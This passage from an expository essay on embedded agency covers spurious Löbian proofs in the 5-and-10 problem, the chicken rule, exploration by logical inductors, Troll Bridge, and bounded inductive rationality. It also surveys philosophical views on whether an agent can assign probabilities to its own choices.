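2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if PA proves S, then S is true. Reaching this conclusion only requires following what two short programs do, so PA can prove it.
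4. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S itself.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. S is true, but only because the agent takes the $5, and it takes the $5 only because it has proved S. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Thinking longer does not help, because the proof is valid and the agent's action confirms it.

The agent above treats the two bills differently, since it takes the $10 unless it finds a reason not to. A fairer agent could look for a proof that gives a value to each action, starting with the shortest, and act on the first one it finds. It would take the $10 here because the universe is so simple that the sensible proof is very short. But if we replace the universe with a complicated program that pays the same amounts, the sensible proof becomes long, while a spurious proof can bypass the complications and stay short.

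Adding uncertainty often fails too. If the agent is only 95% sure that it faces this choice, the spurious proof can still mislead it about that 95%. Or suppose an agent is confident that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects going right to turn out badly, since damaged circuits would make it do other harmful things. If it always goes left for this reason, it may be avoiding a good path.

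### A rule that keeps the agent from proving its choice

A spurious proof uses the fact that the agent won't take an action to show that the action is bad. Researchers have therefore proposed the "chicken rule", which says that if the agent proves it won't take an action, it takes that action. The agent looks for such proofs before it compares any values.

A consistent agent never has to apply this rule, perverse as it looks. Suppose the agent found a proof that it would not take the $10. It would then take the $10 immediately. Its calculation up to that point is finite, so PA could also prove that the agent does take the $10, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, the search never finds a proof that the agent will not take the $10, and the same holds for the $5. The agent also cannot prove which bill it will take, as long as the search is long enough to include the extra step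 from "I will take the $5" to "I will not take the $10".

This also means that the agent cannot prove S. The code of the universe shows that taking the $10 pays $10, while S states that taking it pays nothing. Together they imply that the agent will not take the $10, so a proof of S would quickly lead to a proof of that. The agent cannot find such a proof, so it does not prove S, and it takes the $10.

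This limit does not apply to an observer who searches longer than the agent. Once the agent has acted, the record of its calculation amounts to a proof in PA that it took the $10, but this proof is longer than any the agent examined. The agent does not know its choice in advance because its designer added a rule that prevents it from knowing. Löb's theorem holds whatever the agent's design, but it leads the agent to take the $5 only if the agent treats "if I take the $10, I get nothing" as a statement about what the $10 is worth.

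### An action with probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities encounters a related difficulty when it compares the expected results of its actions. The probability of a result B, given an action A, is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it will not do A, both numbers on the right are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. This always happens to a coherent reasoner that knows its own code and inputs. Its action is provable from what it knows, so it assigns that action probability 1 and every alternative 0.

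A logical inductor need not be certain of its own action, but near-certainty is almost as bad. Suppose it gives "I take the $10" a probability of one in a million, and "I take the $10 and receive $10" a probability of one in ten million. The probability that it receives $10, given that it takes the $10, is then only 10%. If it would otherwise receive nothing, taking the $10 has an expected value of $1, so the agent takes the $5.

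A trader with a better estimate can bet against this one by buying one share in "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" and selling a tenth of a share in "the agent takes the $10". The proceeds from the sale exactly cover the purchase. If the agent takes the $10 and receives it, the trader gains 90 cents. But if the agent takes the $5, all the shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing. The trader therefore never profits from the bad estimate if the agent always takes the $5.

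The fraction is undefined because it divides by 0, but this is a problem only for an agent whose decision rule divides by the probability of its own action. An agent whose rule was simply "take the larger bill" could assign probability 0 to taking the smaller one without trouble.

### Exploring in one round out of a hundred

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it does not rate best. Suppose a logical inductor prices sentences about a long series of rounds, and the agent bases its choice in each round on that day's prices. If the agent prefers the $10 but takes the $5 in 1% of rounds, exploration costs it 0.01 × $5, or 5 cents a round on average. It tries the $5 about ten times in every 1,000 rounds, so it can keep estimating the values of both actions. An agent that wrongly prefers the $5 will likewise take the $10 in 1% of rounds. The trader in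 the example above then collects its 90 cents on some rounds, and prices move until the agent values the $10 correctly.

The agent can do this without dice by taking the $5 whenever it prices the sentence "I take the $5 today" below 1 cent. The sentence is then a version of H with a threshold of 1%, so its price converges to 1 cent by the paradox resistance theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. The share of rounds in which the agent takes the $5 keeps returning to values close to 1%.

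Exploration must be unpredictable to the agent itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that could tell when it was not about to explore might treat those rounds as a separate case and fail to apply what it had learned from exploring. The agent can be about 99% sure of taking the $10, but it cannot be much surer if it is to learn this way. The exploration rate also cannot just shrink toward zero. If the agent explores on day n with probability 1/n, it explores only about 1.11 times on average across days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so its beliefs about what would happen on those days may never improve.

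Exploration can also give the wrong answer, because it shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, and another agent may respond differently to the same action when it can see it coming. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants to hire someone who will not steal. When the agent steals as an exploration, the interviewer cannot foresee the theft, or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing, so the agent learns that stealing is worthwhile. But if the agent stole as a policy, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

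### A bridge that explodes if one crosses for a bad reason

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows how the chicken rule can itself lead an agent to a bad decision. The agent can cross a bridge for 10 points or stay on its side for 0. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10 points.

In one version, the agent gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA. It uses a form of the chicken rule for probabilities: if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to staying, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, and stays if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

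An agent that crossed because it expected to gain 10 points would be safe. Let E be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

1. Suppose PA proves E. The agent then values crossing at −10 and staying at 0.
2. Suppose it crosses all the same. Crossing did not have the higher value, so the agent must have crossed because its probability of crossing was 0. The troll therefore blows up the bridge.
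3. So if PA proves E, then E is true, and PA can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

The agent is now certain that crossing would lose it 10 points, so it stays. Because it regards the explosion as certain, it does not weigh the risk against the possible gain. It would give up a gain of 10 points to avoid a loss of even a millionth of a point, however small the chance it gave to its logic being faulty.

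One commenter thinks this reasoning can sound sane: if crossing would show that my logic is broken, I had better not cross. A reply below the post compares the agent to a chess player, who has to work out the consequences of a move without assuming that she would be insane to play it. Otherwise she may avoid a good move only because it looks insane, even though it looks that way only because she avoids it.

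Random exploration does not rescue the agent if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds and tosses a coin to decide whether to cross in those rounds. If it crosses in all the others, it earns 9.85 points a round on average, even with the occasional explosion. If it stays in all the others, it loses 0.05 points a round. According to the post, an exploring agent based on a logical inductor may cross successfully for a long time, then find the Löbian proof one day and stop. (The post omits the proof of this claim.)

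A reply, *passing troll bridge*, examines how the claim depends on the details of the market. It finds that the standard logical induction algorithm probably does allow this failure, because of how it limits each trader's losses. Once the deductive process lists a theorem, a trader cannot lose by buying shares in it, so its budget no longer stops it from betting enough to outweigh all the other traders. A proof of E would therefore force the agent to believe E, as step 1 of the Löbian argument requires.

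The reply suggests limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, based on the trader's wealth. It then adds a wealthy trader that keeps the estimated value of crossing above that of staying. If a proof of E appeared, the agent could go on disbelieving E and cross anyway. Step 1 would then fail, and so would the whole argument. The wealthy trader would also tend to make money, because most crossings succeed.

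This solution is tentative, and its author calls the design "horribly hacky". It relies on an unproved conjecture about two gamblers with unequal fortunes, and on the assumption that news of explosions does not arrive faster than news of safe crossings. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it, although the reply states that all the theorems in the original paper still hold.

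Demski calls this a catch-22. Without the chicken rule, an agent can be misled by spurious proofs, which he considers much more common than trolls. With the rule, it can fail at the bridge. A learning program that explores but never reasons about proofs can also fail there if all its early crossings are explorations and end in explosions. But if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses and keeps crossing. An agent becomes certain that crossing must be bad by combining logical reasoning with the chicken rule.

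### Agents that test promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid asking what an untaken action would have been worth. They motivate this with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which an agent can take a sure payment of 1/2 or a gamble. The gamble is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment in this problem, and 0 if it chooses the gamble.

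Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical truth and always takes the more valuable option. If it is going to take the sure payment, it knows this and can infer that the gamble is worth 1, so it takes the gamble instead. If it is going to take the gamble, it knows that the gamble is worth 0, so it takes the sure payment. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so such an agent cannot exist.

In the alternative theory, an agent faces a series of decisions, and only the reward it actually receives has a defined value. In each round it chooses an action and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an action and promise a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

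- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must test the hypothesis again and again by doing what it recommends, and the total amount by which rewards fall short of promises in these tests must grow without limit.

Following the hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect 1/2" always yields the expected 1/2, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round onwards, the agent's estimate must be at least 1/2, so its average reward must also reach at least 1/2. Since the gamble pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the sure payment in nearly all rounds.

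By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take the $10 bill. If $10 counts as a reward of 1, following the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" always earns the expected reward, so the agent must come to earn 1 on average. The agent never needs to divide by the probability of taking the $5, so a confident prediction of its own choice would do no harm.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is less. The highest bidder determines the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. If a hypothesis that recommends the $10 wins with 0.6 in its account, it pays 0.6, receives 1 and ends the round with 1. A hypothesis that recommends the $5 but promises 1 pays up to 1 for a reward of 0.5, and soon has too little left to win.

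Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. But the total paid to all of them in round 1,000 is only about 0.0016, so unsuccessful tests become rare. These tests let the agent explore without having to act at random.

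The theory also limits how well hypotheses can predict the agent's own action. If a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to do, it could always recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, yet it would reject the hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1. This would violate the second condition. An agent that keeps facing real choices with estimates below 1 must therefore take longer to compute than the hypotheses it considers. The extra time can be small, since the auction can run in the hypotheses' time limit multiplied by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly.

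Many other learning methods do require agents to act at random to keep regret low. Regret is the difference between the reward of the best action and the reward received. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. Suppose option A pays 1/4 plus half the probability that the agent chooses A, and option B pays the same as A plus a quarter of that probability. An agent that always chooses A gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B gets only 1/4 but has no regret, because A would also have paid 1/4.

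Like the logical induction criterion, these conditions constrain only what happens in the long run, so an agent may choose badly in any particular round. The theorem showing that the agent gets the $10 also requires an option with a guaranteed payoff. Crossing the troll's bridge has no guaranteed payoff, because its value depends on why the agent crosses, so the theorem guarantees only the value of staying.

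### Trusting a choice without knowing what it will be

An agent may have good reason to trust its later choices even if it cannot predict them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent does not want to change how it will act later. The agent in the paper responds to each observation with the action that looks best according to its starting probabilities, as if it were choosing in advance how to respond.

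The agent is certain that its action will be whatever this rule selects, but it need not know which action that is. Demski and colleagues make this assumption because of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's principle that an account of trust must allow for a later self whose actions the earlier self cannot predict. Similarly, before a chess player has found her move, she can be sure that she will play the best one she can find.

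Another of their assumptions nearly removes this freedom. It requires the agent to expect at least as much from "the best action, whichever it is" as from the best action it can name. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the principle. Under these and several other assumptions, including that each self-modification changes only one response, they show that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

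The paper presents the result as a sketch. The result relies on an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. According to the paper, the 2013 reflection principle would handle such expectations consistently but not computably.

### Whether a deliberator can put odds on her own choice

The arguments so far concern agents that could go wrong by knowing too much about their next action. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi go further and deny that a person can assign any probability to her options while she is still deliberating. James Joyce and Alan Hájek reject this view.

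Betting shows why someone might deny that an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions. Suppose you can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and someone offers you a $90 ticket that pays $100 if you take the $5. If you buy the ticket and take the $5, you end up with a gain of $15, compared with $10 if you skip the ticket and take the $10. Your willingness to buy therefore doesn't show that you already thought you were at least 90% likely to take the $5, because you can make the ticket pay by choosing to take it.

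Another argument against such probabilities is that they would license bad reasoning of the form "I will probably do this, so I should". Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes Joyce's reply. Joyce agrees that this reasoning is always fallacious, but points out that standard decision theories do not permit it. In these theories, an action's value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by the probability of each result given that the person performs the action. The calculation does not use the probability that she will perform it, so a $10 bill is worth $10 to her whether she thinks herself 20% or 99% likely to take it.

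This reply is convincing for ordinary choices. But if the theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities, the reply does not cover an action with probability 0, because probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Askell adds the case of someone like Bob who enjoys defying predictions. His beliefs about what he will do can reasonably influence what he does, without any fallacy. But his case supports only her weaker claim that accurate prediction is not always possible, which she thinks may not be very troubling.

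Other agents can easily predict themselves. If an agent's rule is to do whatever it predicts it will do, all its predictions come true. *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that for an agent that models its own thinking well enough, predicting an action and deciding on it amount to the same thing. The post gives self-confidence as an imperfect example. People who believe they can improve may work at it and succeed, while people who believe they can't may not try, so either belief can make itself true. The post recommends choosing the most useful of these self-fulfilling beliefs.

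Commenters object that what someone predicts she will do can differ from what she decides to do. She may know that she will stay in bed and still wish that she would get up. One also argues that we can know what an agent will do and still consider the alternatives. For example, we can know which move a tic-tac-toe program will make and still ask what would happen if it made another.

Demski and Garrabrant make a similar observation about people. If you know that you will take the $10 and someone asks what would happen if you took the $5, you may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind". This does no harm, because you still conclude that taking the $5 would be worse. But an agent that always takes the $5 could have an equally absurd belief about the $10. It would predict its own action correctly every time and never find out that it was losing money because of the belief.
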